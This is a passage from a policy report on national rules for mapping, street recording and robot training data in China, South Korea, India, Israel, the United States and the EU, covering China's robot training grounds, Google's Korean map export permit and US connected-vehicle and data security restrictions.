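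NavInfo has a commercial interest in the standards. At the 2026 Beijing motor show it introduced recording equipment, compliance services and six data packages for machines that include humanoids, industrial arms and four-legged robots. If the standards resemble NavInfo's formats, its competitors will have to convert their data but its customers will not. But other firms in the group can object, and a standard that suited only one seller would probably attract few users.

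### Robot training grounds

The Chinese state does more to supply data for robots than to restrict it. The government's annual work report first named embodied AI as an industry of the future in March 2025. Cities and provinces have since helped pay for training grounds, which are buildings with mock kitchens, shops and production lines where people guide robots through tasks and record the results.

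The fullest account of these sites is a 2026 study by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT counted more than 70 training grounds in operation at the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned. They cluster around Shanghai, Beijing and the Pearl River Delta, but smaller cities have them too, because rents are lower and factories are close by.

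The robot maker AgiBot built a data factory for its own use in 2024. In January 2025 Shanghai opened the Kirin training ground, China's first for many different kinds of humanoid robot. Eight national government departments later called for humanoid training grounds in an action plan on AI in manufacturing, and 18 provincial-level regions issued more than 40 supporting policies between 2024 and June 2026.

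A training ground's work usually runs in this order:

1. Its staff choose a task, such as sorting parts, and write a procedure for it.
2. Workers repeat the task many times. Some control a robot remotely, while others wear a camera on the head or hold a gripper like the robot's own.
3. Technicians align the video with the movements and label each step.
4. Inspectors remove private or commercially sensitive material and reject faulty recordings.
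5. Engineers train a model on what remains, try it on a real robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next.

Many sites don't reach the fifth step. They sell the recordings and leave the buyer to find out whether they are useful.

These indoor sites raise few mapping questions and mainly serve Chinese customers. CAICT says leading domestic robot and model companies buy most of the data, followed by universities. There is some trade abroad. In May 2026 the robotics company PaXini prepared to sell data to foreign customers through a free-trade zone in Tianjin, after establishing that the data contained no personal information or important data.

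### How much usable data do the training grounds produce?

CAICT estimates that the sites already open will produce about 10 million hours of data in 2026. It puts the world's stock of usable, high-quality real-world data at between a few hundred thousand and about a million hours. If both figures covered the same kind of data, China would be recording at least ten times the world's stock in a single year.

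They are not about the same thing. CAICT warns that the amount a site can record is not the amount a developer can train on, and it gives no total for usable output. Some idea of the difference comes from its figures on robots. Most sites that publish numbers have about 100 robots. CAICT also quotes an outside estimate that assumes each robot records two useful hours a day on 300 days a year. Seventy sites would then produce:

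70 × 100 × 2 × 300 = 4.2 million hours

That is well under half of 10 million, even before subtracting rejected recordings. The rest would have to come from longer shifts, bigger sites, or people using head cameras and hand-held grippers, whose recordings cost less but need converting before a robot can use them. The calculation is rough because a few sites are much larger than the rest.

In the same outside estimate, a general-purpose robot model would have 55 billion parameters and need about 1.1 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers cut training data. A robot that issues eight commands a second, at three tokens each, produces 86,400 tokens an hour. Collecting enough tokens would therefore take about 12.7 million hours, or a year's work from 21,200 robots. The token requirement comes from a rule for language models, and nobody knows whether it holds for robots.

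CAICT's study identifies four weaknesses in the training grounds.

The first problem is that many sites record similar tasks. Of the sites that disclose their settings, 86% include factory work, and many choose tasks that are easy to record and to show visitors. In mock homes, robots repeatedly fold clothes and tidy tables. Few sites record tasks like pulling tangled wet washing out of a machine and hanging it up, which a useful household robot would have to do. The tables the robots tidy are also much alike, so a model learns little about other tables.

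Another problem is data quality. Each step between recording and training can ruin data. Sites use different sensors, and their staff move in different ways, which a model may learn as part of the task. CAICT cites a test by Alibaba's Qwen team on RoboMIND, an open robot dataset. In 81% of the recordings from one type of arm, the commands did not match the way the arm then moved. The result doesn't measure data quality at the training grounds, but it shows how large the losses can be.

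Sharing data is also difficult. A model trained on one robot often performs badly on another, and sites define the same task differently. Almost every robot company has built its own data factory and regards its collection methods as a trade secret. The standards group that NavInfo leads could help with formats, but it can't make competitors want to share.

The market for robot data hardly works yet. Buyers have few ways to check data before they pay, prices vary widely, and it is often unclear whether a recording belongs to the site, the robot's owner or someone else. CAICT calculates that a site that costs 50 million yuan (about $7 million) and produces 100,000 hours of data a year would take more than three years to recover its costs, even if it sold everything. Data from remote-controlled robots costs about 275 yuan an hour to produce at scale, and far more at a small site.

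CAICT's criticisms deserve weight because the institute and its partners had reasons to soften them. A Shanghai humanoid-robot company co-published the study, and AgiBot contributed to it. The state planning agency had raised a related concern in November 2025, warning that more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoid robots, many of them similar.

It is therefore too early to say that state support has given Chinese developers a lead in robot data. Generalist AI, an American company, trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of real-world data without a national network of training grounds. It reported in April 2026 that the model succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones. Some Chinese data has also helped foreign developers, including NVIDIA, which used AgiBot's open recordings to train *Cosmos 3*. China's clearest advantage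 is the number of robots, rooms and operators it has ready, which could produce a lead later if the sites fix their quality problems.

### The national 3D map

China is also building a detailed 3D model of the whole country. In February 2022 the Ministry of Natural Resources told local governments to press ahead with a programme called Real-Scene 3D China. It set these targets:

| Layer | Target for 2025 | Target for 2035 |
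|---|---|---|
| Terrain, for all land and the main islands | A height point every 5 metres | A point every 2 metres or closer |
| Cities | Imagery with 5-centimetre detail, covering most prefecture-level cities | The same detail or finer, extended to some county-level cities |

A 5-metre grid has 40,000 points per square kilometre, and a 2-metre grid has 250,000. The city layer, at 5 centimetres per pixel, has 400 million pixels per square kilometre, enough to show a 15-centimetre lane line three pixels wide. Planners can use the layer to judge the shadow of a new tower or the path of a flood. It comes close to showing what a car needs to know about a road, but it is not an HD map. It doesn't record which signal controls which lane, and it goes out of date when workers repaint the road.

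The programme produces geospecific data, which an AI developer could use to build realistic streets for a simulator, help a drone find its position, or give a delivery robot a prior map. The data is much less useful for training a geotypical model. Aircraft and survey vehicles capture a city at one moment, so the data doesn't show how a cyclist swerves round a parked van, and it contains no driver actions for a model to learn from.

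Access would follow the same rules as other mapping in China. A foreign robot maker could not help produce the city models and would need permission to use detailed ones. Chinese companies with surveying licences can bid for the work and gain experience from it. So far there is little public evidence that any of them has used the national model to train better AI for cars or robots.

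## How do South Korea, India and other states control mapping data?

While China restricts the recording of streets, South Korea mainly restricts the detailed maps that its government makes. For 19 years Google could not export these maps, and it did not offer driving directions in South Korea. In February 2026 the government granted Google a conditional export permit, and in November it found that Google had met the conditions.

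### What a 1:5,000 map shows

The dispute was about a map at a scale of 1:5,000, on which one centimetre represents 50 metres. A house 10 metres wide is 2 millimetres across, and a 3.5-metre traffic lane is 0.7 millimetres. On a 1:25,000 map, the house is only 0.4 millimetres across and the lane is too narrow to draw to scale. A digital map can be displayed at any size, but its scale still indicates how much detail the surveyors recorded.

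The 1:5,000 map is much coarser than an HD map, although Korean newspapers call it a "high-precision map". A line 0.2 millimetres wide on it covers a metre of ground, whereas HD maps record road geometry at centimetre level. The map is detailed enough to guide a pedestrian to the right side street but not to keep a car in its lane.

Reports differ on how detailed Google's South Korean map data was before the export permit. Jung (2026), in *Map Export After 20 Years*, writes that Google's Korean service used 1:25,000 maps. The Asia Business Daily reports in *High-Precision Map Export Approved Under US Trade Pressure* that Google was already using 1:5,000 data from the navigation service T Map, which had passed a security review. If the second account is right, the permit matters more for where Google can process the data than for what it can show.

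### The export ban

South Korea restricts the export of mapping data under the *Act on the Establishment, Management, etc. of Spatial Data* (2014). The 2016 English version bars anyone from taking maps or survey photographs abroad without the land minister's permission if they come from the "fundamental survey", which the ministry carries out as the basis for all other surveying. If their release could harm national security or another important national interest, a consultative body must also approve the export. Its members come from the land, defence, foreign and unification ministries, the National Intelligence Service and several other departments. The same rules apply to surveys by local governments and other public bodies.

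According to Digital Today, companies need approval to export any map more detailed than 1:25,000.

The Act puts private surveys in a separate category, and the 2016 text does not ban exporting them. A foreign carmaker that filmed Korean streets with its own cameras would therefore seem to fall outside the export ban, although privacy law and the rules on military sites would still apply. In China, the same filming would count as surveying.

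Korean companies can use more detailed data than Google's permit covers. In October 2023 the land ministry opened a secure zone in Seoul where users can analyse restricted data, such as very precise or 3D data with coordinates. In March 2024 it extended the supply of such data from spatial-information and location-information businesses to companies in any industry that pass a security screening. A Korean self-driving firm can therefore apply for 3D data that Google cannot export.

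South Korean law does not specify what an applicant must do to get a permit to export map data. In 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, recommended that the law list the criteria, including blurring facilities, deleting coordinates and keeping servers in Korea. It also recommended that vice-ministers replace directors on the consultative body. Without fixed criteria, the terms are open to negotiation, as Google's third application showed.

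### Two refusals and a third application

Google applied to export South Korea's high-precision map data in 2007 and again in 2016. The government refused both times because the maps could expose military bases. The Korean War of 1950–53 ended in an armistice rather than a peace treaty. According to JURIST's *South Korea conditionally approves Google's high-precision map data export*, the government had long insisted on keeping detailed mapping data on servers in the country.

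Google applied for the third time in February 2025. The consultative body put off its decision in May, August and November. By then Google had offered to blur sensitive sites and hide coordinates, but it would not build a data centre in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily notes that running one would require Google to pay Korean corporate tax. Google eventually proposed to use a Korean partner's servers, and the government accepted.

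American trade pressure grew over the same period. US trade officials had for years called the restrictions a trade barrier and described South Korea as "the only market in the world" with such limits, according to *Korea clears exporting map data for Google, ends 19-year dispute* (Moon, 2026). This was an overstatement, since China and India also limit the export of precise map data. In November 2025 the two governments promised in a joint statement to ease cross-border transfers of location data. Early in 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, and his administration turned to Section 301, a law that allows tariffs on countries whose trade practices it judges unfair. South Korea approved the map data export within weeks.

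Moon attributes the decision to this pressure rather than to any shift in the arguments over security or tax. A government official told Korean media that Seoul had weighed "which cards we could play without compromising national interests". The strongest evidence for Moon's view is that the government dropped its demand for a data centre. But Google had also made concessions, agreeing to hide coordinates and have the raw data processed in Korea. The announcement did not formally link the permit to the trade talks.

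### The conditions and the finding of November 2026

The consultative body approved the export on 27 February 2026. On 13 November it reviewed Google's final report and found that the company had met the security conditions. The table combines the conditions in Financial News' *MOLIT Grants Conditional Approval for Export of Google's High-Precision Maps* (2026) with the progress that Park (2026) describes in *Government Confirms Google Met Map Export Conditions*.

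| Condition | What Google had done by 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hide coordinates for Korean territory in Google Maps and Google Earth | Removed them from the web and mobile versions, and built a control that blocks app updates if they would show them again |
| Use only satellite and aerial images that have been through security processing | Signed a contract on 31 August to receive them through a Korean partner. Until they arrive, Google masks the sites it has identified itself, including in old images |
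| Hide military and security sites in Street View | Deleted images inside those sites and on roads within 50 metres of them, with more deletions to follow |
| Have a Korean partner process the raw map on servers in Korea | Signed a contract on 31 August |
| Export only the base map and transport network, without contour lines | Export had not begun, and the government has to review the data before it leaves |
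| Prepare for security emergencies, with a "red button" for urgent threats and a map officer in Korea | Set out its response plan, with the president of Google Korea as map officer |

The government can suspend or revoke the permit if Google commits serious or continuing breaches. When it made its finding, however, some of the conditions existed only as contracts. The processed images had not arrived and no map data had left the country.

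Google would normally need to know where a secret base is to blur it, so the government blurs the images itself and supplies them through the partner. This way, Google does not directly receive the locations and sizes of such sites. Google must use the images without changing them.

Map updates follow a similar process. If a new base opens, the government asks the partner to correct the map on its servers in Korea, and Google then receives the corrected version.

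The partner is TMAP Mobility, the company behind T Map, according to industry sources in The Korea Times' *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026). In March 2025 it had argued against the export, alongside Naver and Kakao. Its role now resembles that of a Chinese licence holder, which handles the raw data for a foreign company. But Google receives the processed map abroad, which few foreign companies in China could expect.

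### Who owns the Korean partner?

The government relies on TMAP being subject to Korean law, but that became less reassuring in December. In *Google to Start Directions Service Early Next Year*, Byun (2026) reports that TMAP was expected to be sold to the American bank Goldman Sachs. An industry source asked whether a foreign-owned company would still count as a domestic partner, even if its servers stayed in Korea.

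In a report to parliament, the state mapping agency cited the penalties for sending data abroad in an amended spatial data law, which took effect on 3 December 2026. The penalties may deter a new owner from leaking the map, but they do not determine whether TMAP could keep its role.

Another change may make the rules easier for officials to alter. In June 2026 the land ministry held a hearing on a draft decree that would move the details of spatial data security out of a presidential decree. The land and defence ministers and the intelligence service would instead agree on the details and publish them as a notice. Byun reported that companies in the sector feared closed-door decisions and easier exports.

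Google planned to begin exporting the map before the end of 2026 and to offer directions in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps as early as January.

### Apple's request

Apple applied for the same map in February 2023. It wanted to improve its Find My device tracker, Apple Pay in Korea and navigation in cars that use CarPlay, according to Asia News Network's *Apple joins Google in push to export South Korea's high-precision map data* (2025). The government refused on security grounds. Apple applied again in June 2025, and that December the government extended the deadline because Apple wanted to revise its application.

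The Korea Times (2025) reported that the main open question at that point was whether Apple would commit to a data centre in Korea, which the government considered essential. Less than three months later, the government approved Google without one. It will find it hard to insist on a data centre for Apple if Apple offers to use a Korean partner's servers instead. Edaily (2026) noted in November that Google's terms could set a precedent for Apple and other foreign companies.

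The law lets officials consider national security and other national interests, so they could judge a Chinese applicant differently from an American one. One industry source told The Asia Business Daily that the government would also have no grounds to refuse Chinese companies, but that claim is too strong. The lack of written criteria gives officials more room to treat applicants differently, though it also makes any refusal harder to defend in a trade dispute.

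### The objections of Naver, Kakao and other Korean companies

Naver, which runs South Korea's main web portal, and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, both use 1:5,000 maps. They and TMAP argued that access to the same base map would let Google copy their core services without matching their investment in Korea. The state spends about 150 billion won (roughly $100 million) a year making precise maps, and an official at a surveying firm objected to giving them to a foreign company for free. Others complained that Google pays little Korean corporate tax because it has no permanent base in the country.

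Google could take users from the Korean map apps, but Naver starts with a large lead. In October 2026 Naver Map had 31.2 million monthly users, TMAP 15.1 million, Kakao Map 13.8 million and Google Maps 10.5 million. Google had reached that number without driving directions, which suggests it could grow quickly once it has them. Jung expects no sudden change, because the Korean apps have built up local information and everyday features over many years.

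The largest estimate of the damage comes from Jeong Jin-do, a professor at the Korea National University of Education. Jeong used a model of the whole economy to forecast losses of 150 to 197 trillion won (roughly $100 billion to $140 billion) over 10 years in eight industries, including maps, platforms, transport and construction. That is at least 100 times what the state spends on the maps over the same period. The forecast depends heavily on how much business the model assumes Google would take from Korean firms, and the service has not yet started.

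Companies also fear the effect on self-driving cars and digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of real places. A source in Jung's article worried that Google's influence could spread from maps into these industries and make the country's digital infrastructure dependent on it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Experts doubt Google's blurring tactic can resolve Korea's security concerns* (2025) describes a further risk, that Korean mapping skills could weaken until the country has to buy sensitive maps of itself from abroad. This would happen only if the state stopped making its own maps, which the permit does not require.

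In response, the consultative body recommended more public support for the industry, including 3D maps, specialist training and "spatial AI", meaning AI that works with places and objects in three dimensions. It also told Google to present a plan for helping Korean mapping and AI companies. Google Korea prepared a private industry forum for 23 November 2026. But a source in the Korean mapping and platform industry told Byun that Google's earlier promises had been mostly for show and that the test would be whether it invested money.

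### Can Google train AI on the Korean map?

None of the published conditions mentions AI training. The closest condition, according to The Korea Times' *Korea conditionally approves Google request to export map data* (2026), allows Google to use the map only for navigation and directions. On a plain reading, this would stop Google from using it to train a robot or a driverless car. A model that predicts journey times is a harder case, because Google could call it part of a navigation service. Waymo and Google have the same parent company, but a robotaxi service would seem to need its own permit.

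South Korea's government can check the data before it leaves the country and inspect the finished app, but it would find it much harder to see how Google uses the data on its own computers abroad. The red button and the power to suspend the permit could cut off future data, but neither would remove what a model had already learned.

The data would be of limited use for a world model. Google will receive the base map, road network, road names, lane counts, speed limits and road geometry. These could help a developer lay out a simulated Korean street, as NVIDIA's simulator does with road drawings. But the map contains no video, lidar or driver actions, so a model trained on it could not learn how Seoul taxis change lanes.

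TMAP has driving data from the phones of its 15 million users, but the Straits Times reports that its cooperation with Google covers only static information such as roads, buildings and addresses, not personal data, live locations or driving routes. Google's own Street View pictures of Korea may be more useful for training than the exported map. The published conditions require Google to delete pictures near sensitive sites but don't limit training on the rest.

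Some Korean advocates of map control would dispute this ranking. In a review for the National Assembly Library, Kim (2026) describes a book in which Kim In-hyun, the head of a Korean mapping company, treats precise digital maps as a core asset from which AI learns the real world. This view applies much better to a geospecific model, such as a delivery robot's stored layout of a district, than to a geotypical one.

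### India's accuracy thresholds

India now lets its own companies make maps freely but bars foreign access to the most precise data. Before 2021, surveying and publishing detailed maps usually required official permission. A 2016 draft bill proposed fines of up to 1 billion rupees for handling map data without a licence, but it never became law.

In February 2021 India's Department of Science and Technology issued guidelines that removed the need for licences, security clearances and prior approval. Indian entities now certify their own compliance. These entities are citizens, public bodies, and companies that resident Indian citizens own or control, so the Indian subsidiary of a foreign carmaker does not normally qualify.

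Foreign companies face limits that begin at these accuracy thresholds:

- 1 metre for horizontal position
- 3 metres for height
- 1 milligal for measurements of gravity, which is about a millionth of its normal strength
- 10 metres for the depth of the sea within 500 metres of the shore, and 100 metres beyond that

India allows only Indian entities to create or own map data finer than its accuracy thresholds, and they must store and process that data in India. HD maps are much finer than the thresholds. A foreign company could hold a map about as accurate as a phone's satellite positioning, which is often several metres off.

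India's guidelines reserve street-view surveys and mapping from moving vehicles for Indian entities, regardless of accuracy. A foreign company therefore cannot avoid the rule by fitting a less accurate satellite receiver to its survey car. It is less clear how the rule applies to a car that records video to improve its driving software without making a map. The cautious course is to hire an Indian company to do the recording.

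Foreign companies can license the finer data from Indian companies, but only to serve customers in India. They must access it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they may not pass the data through their own servers, reuse it or resell it. For example, if a foreign navigation app needs the lane layout at a junction in Pune, the customer's phone can request it from the Indian supplier's server and display it, but the app company never holds a copy.

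This arrangement suits navigation, which needs a small piece of the map at a time, but not training, which needs the whole collection. An Indian partner could train the model in India and pass the weights to the foreign company. The guidelines cover maps and data but do not mention model weights. As in China, the case for allowing their export would be stronger for a geotypical model than for a geospecific one.

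### Street View and driving data in India

Google's Street View in India shows how foreign companies work under these rules. Police in Bengaluru stopped Google's camera cars in 2011, and the Indian government refused permission again in 2016. Street View launched in July 2022 with pictures of ten cities. Two Indian companies, Genesys International and Tech Mahindra, collected the pictures, own them and license them to Google. They had covered about 150,000 kilometres of road by the launch.

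This gives Indian companies an asset they can sell more than once. Genesys, for example, can supply street data to carmakers as well as to Google. Like a Chinese licence holder, it benefits from a rule that prevents foreign customers from doing the work themselves. Unlike in China, any Indian-owned company can enter the business without a licence, so competitors can appear more easily.

Developers outside India can learn what Indian traffic looks like despite the rules. In 2018 researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad and Intel released the India Driving Dataset, with about 10,000 labelled images from 182 drives. It shows auto-rickshaws, animals and unmarked road edges that are rare in European datasets. It is far too small to train a world model, but developers can use it to check whether software trained elsewhere recognises what is on an Indian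 road.

### India's 2022 policy and later changes

India's National Geospatial Policy of December 2022 set targets for public mapping and left the limits on foreign companies in place. It calls for maps by 2030 at a resolution of 5 to 10 centimetres for towns and rural areas and 50 to 100 centimetres for forests and wasteland, and for digital twins of major cities and towns by 2035. These are geospecific data, like China's national 3D model, and only Indian entities could hold the precise versions.

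India's 2025 budget added a National Geospatial Mission with 1 billion rupees (about $12 million) for its first year, mainly to improve basic mapping, land records and urban planning. That is a tiny fraction of what it would cost to map the whole country at 5 to 10 centimetres. The mission paid for more data but did not change the 2021 thresholds.

Since February 2022 India has also banned imports of most complete drones, while allowing parts. A foreign drone company must therefore have its machines assembled in India and work out who may hold the survey data. The ban serves industrial policy as much as data control, since it protects Indian drone makers from cheaper Chinese models.

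### Satellite images of Israel

Israel is unusual because the main limit on images of its territory is in American law. The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids American companies to sell satellite images of Israel that are sharper than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. The US agency that licenses private imaging satellites decides how sharp the images can be under this rule.

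For more than 20 years the limit was 2 metres per pixel, at which a car is about two pixels long. By the 2010s the European company Airbus was selling images with half-metre detail, and in 2018 the archaeologists Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini argued that the limit no longer matched the law's own test. In 2020 the US government lowered the limit to 0.4 metres per pixel. The area once covered by one pixel is now covered by 25, and a car is about 11 pixels long.

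The restriction lasted while American companies were the main source of sharp commercial images, and it loosened once a European competitor offered better ones. The amendment also applies only to satellites, so it does not cover a carmaker's cameras, which record Israeli streets in far more detail.

### The regimes compared

The table describes the rules as they apply to maps and street recordings. China's are set out in detail in the earlier sections.

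| State | Who may collect | Where control begins | Whether export is possible | What foreign firms do in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Licence holders. Foreign-invested firms cannot make navigation maps | At any precision, since street images and point clouds already count as surveying data | Only with official approval, and a security assessment for important data | Work through a licence holder, train in China or buy Chinese software |
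| South Korea | The state makes the base map. The export ban in the 2016 text does not cover private surveys | Maps more detailed than 1:25,000 | Yes, case by case. Google's is the first permit for a foreign company | Google uses a Korean partner's servers. Apple has applied |
| India | Indian entities only for street-level surveys and for data finer than the thresholds | 1 metre horizontally and 3 metres vertically, but at any accuracy for street-level surveys | Not for data finer than the thresholds | License data through an API, or have Indian partners record the streets, as Google does |
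| Israel (satellite images under US law) | American satellite companies, within the limit | Finer than 0.4 metres per pixel | American companies may sell images up to the limit | Buy sharper images from non-American suppliers where they exist |

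## How do the United States and Europe restrict data collected by foreign vehicles and robots?

The United States has no general mapping licence, so an American, German or British company can drive camera cars there without federal permission to make maps. The training data for GAIA-2, a model from the British company Wayve, includes American roads. The federal government instead restricts Chinese and Russian suppliers of cars and software, and limits the data that American companies may pass to China and five other countries. European Union law regulates street footage mainly as personal data, whoever records it, though some European armed forces now keep Chinese cars off their sites.

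A few narrow American laws cover recording itself. It is a crime to photograph designated military installations without permission. States also license land surveyors, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld North Carolina's decision to stop an unlicensed drone operator from selling measured aerial maps. These state licences are meant to protect customers from bad surveys, not to keep foreigners out.

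### The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) is the US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that can communicate with outside networks. The bureau's online summary, *Connected Vehicles*, describes three bans:

| What the rule bans | When the ban starts |
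|---|---|
| Sale of connected cars by companies under Chinese or Russian control, even if the software and parts come from elsewhere | Model year 2027 |
| Import or sale of cars with Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
| Import of Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year |

Connectivity covers the modems, antennas and software that let a car communicate by mobile network, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite. Automated driving means Level 3 and above, where the car can drive itself. The rule covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which excludes buses and heavy lorries.

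Some Chinese technology remains legal under these definitions. Level 2 software does not count as automated driving. The rule also exempts most open-source software. Software components from before 17 March 2026 are exempt too, unless a company controlled by a foreign adversary has altered or maintained them since.

The most important exemption for mapping covers sensors. The bureau accepted that Chinese lidar poses a security risk, but chose to regulate the equipment that sends data out of the car. A car may therefore use Chinese lidar to measure American streets, provided that a permitted system controls the car's connection.

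The bureau mainly fears that the Chinese government could obtain data from cars or control them remotely. It cites Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the security services. It also warns that someone could manipulate driving software to "detect, capture, and retain information about specific geographic areas". Of its concerns, this is the closest to China's worry about foreign mapping.

### Who counts as Chinese, and what happened in 2026

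A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters in China or is organised under Chinese law. It also counts if a Chinese owner has the power to decide important matters, for example through a large minority stake, board seats or a contract, even if the owner has never used that power. Employing Chinese citizens is not enough by itself.

Chinese ownership can keep a brand's new cars off the US market even if they are built there. In June 2026 the Commerce Department refused to let Polestar, a Swedish electric-car brand controlled by China's Geely group, keep selling new cars, even though the Polestar 3 is built in South Carolina, as Popa (2026) reports in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*. The refusal applies from model year 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*.

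American companies also need permission if their cars contain restricted software. Ford asked to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3, Creating a "Trusted Supplier" Program* (2026) that the department has granted some carmakers permits, but with time limits and other significant restrictions.

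On 18 June 2026, the department created another route that lets a parts or software supplier apply for approval of a product the rule would otherwise ban. If the department judges the risk acceptable, it lists the product on a register, and eligible carmakers can use it without a permit of their own. Carmakers and importers under Chinese or Russian control cannot use this route.

The rule also bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from running commercial services with self-driving cars in the United States. A Chinese robotaxi company therefore cannot avoid the sales ban by keeping ownership of its fleet, and it cannot collect driving data from paid trips. The rule does not cover footage that American companies record, which is a matter for the Justice Department.

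### The data security programme

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) bans or restricts deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to sensitive American data. An American company may not sell them such data or license access to it. It must meet security requirements to hire a supplier or employee, or accept an investor, with links to one of these countries. The main provisions took effect in April 2025, and the auditing and due diligence duties took effect that October.

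Most of the programme applies only to data in bulk. Wiley's *DOJ and CISA Issue New National Security Program to Regulate Foreign Access* lists the thresholds, which include:

- precise location data on more than 1,000 American devices
- biometric identifiers, such as facial images, of more than 1,000 people
- financial or health data on more than 10,000 people

Location data counts as precise if it places a person or device within 1,000 metres. A carmaker that gave a Shanghai software supplier the positions of 1,001 American customers' cars would exceed the 1,000-device threshold. Waymo's fleet has roughly four times that many cars.

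When a company combines different types of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies to the mixed dataset. This rule and the thresholds remain in the eCFR, the U.S. government's online edition of its regulations. For example, a robotaxi company's payment records for 5,000 passengers fall below the limit for financial data, but if the file also contains facial images of the passengers, the limit of 1,000 applies.

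The US Justice Department's data security program covers precise location data from listed areas around sensitive government sites, whatever its volume. Mayer Brown's *DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) counts 736 of these areas, each defined by latitude and longitude. The text in CustomsMobile's *Government-related data* sets no minimum volume, so a single position recorded by one car at a listed base would be covered.

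The programme would do little to stop a Chinese developer from acquiring video for a world model, because the developer could probably buy American street footage with faces blurred and coordinates deleted. Seven test cars that each recorded for 2,000 hours a year could collect as much video in a year as GAIA-2 was trained on. Seven devices are far below the American threshold, but the footage would far exceed China's volume limit. Blurring matters because unblurred faces could count as biometric identifiers. Deleting the coordinates would do much more to avoid restrictions than it would in China, because American law does not treat pictures of streets as surveying data.

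### The bill to ban Chinese cars

Congress may soon write a stricter version of the connected-vehicle rule into law. Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in April, and a House version followed in May. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 22 July (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026), but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, still wanted substantial changes (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026).

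A Senate bill to permanently ban Chinese cars would count a carmaker as Chinese if its Chinese ownership exceeded 15%. Mercedes-Benz has nearly 20% passive Chinese ownership. *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul held up the bill in September partly because it could unfairly affect the company.

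In early December the sponsors announced a deal in principle between the two chambers. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) sets out the latest House text:

- It covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- The ban on vehicles would start on 1 January 2027, and the software ban would apply from model year 2027.
- The hardware ban would start on 1 January 2030 and would include some electronics in electric-car batteries.
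- Fines would be $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.
- The law would expire after 15 years unless the Commerce secretary extended it.

The House could vote on the bill in the week of 7 December 2026. According to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, it needs a two-thirds majority there. It then has to pass the Senate and needs the signature of President Trump, who has invited Chinese carmakers to build factories in the United States.

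In the short term the law would change little for Chinese brands. Tariffs and the existing rule already keep their cars out, according to Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026). The law's larger effect would be to prevent a later administration from repealing the ban by regulation.

The sponsors also give economic reasons for the ban. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls Chinese-made cars "rolling data collection devices" but mentions American manufacturing first. His Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, focuses on subsidies, unfair trade and jobs.

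### Lidar, drones and humanoid robots

American restrictions on other machines that record their surroundings vary much more. Drones face the broadest restriction and humanoid robots one of the narrowest.

| Machine | Measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Ban on purchase and use by the Defense Department of lidar from China and some other countries | Law, with effect from June 2026 |
| Lidar | SAFE LiDAR Act, which would phase out Chinese lidar more widely | Bill introduced in the House in December 2025 |
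| Drones | Ban on federal purchases of Chinese drones | Law since December 2023 |
| Drones | Refusal of radio approval for new models of foreign-made drone | In force since December 2025, with some exemptions |
| Humanoid and other ground robots | American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models | Bill introduced in March 2026 |

The drone measure comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve devices with radios before companies can sell them. The measure covers new models from every foreign country, not only China, but existing models remain legal to sell and fly. In January 2026 the FCC temporarily exempted drones that the Pentagon had approved or that had enough American content. That month the Commerce Department withdrew its plan for a rule on Chinese drones.

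The robotics bill concerns only federal use, so a private company could still buy a Chinese humanoid for an American warehouse. The connected-vehicle rule wouldn't apply either, because it covers vehicles made mainly for public roads. The Justice Department's programme could apply if the robot sent precise location data to its maker. However, the programme's threshold is more than 1,000 devices, and one warehouse is unlikely to have that many robots.

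### Street recordings under European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a recording if someone could identify a person from it. Faces and number plates can make footage personal data. A company that films streets needs a legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. It should collect no more than it needs, tell people about the filming and protect the files. The same duties apply to French and Chinese carmakers.

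Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg in 2019 and noticed unusual cameras, which were recording traffic to train and test a driver-assistance system. The car lacked the required signs telling passers-by about the filming. In 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state, fined the company €1.1 million for the missing signs and for gaps in its paperwork. The authority did not object to the research itself.

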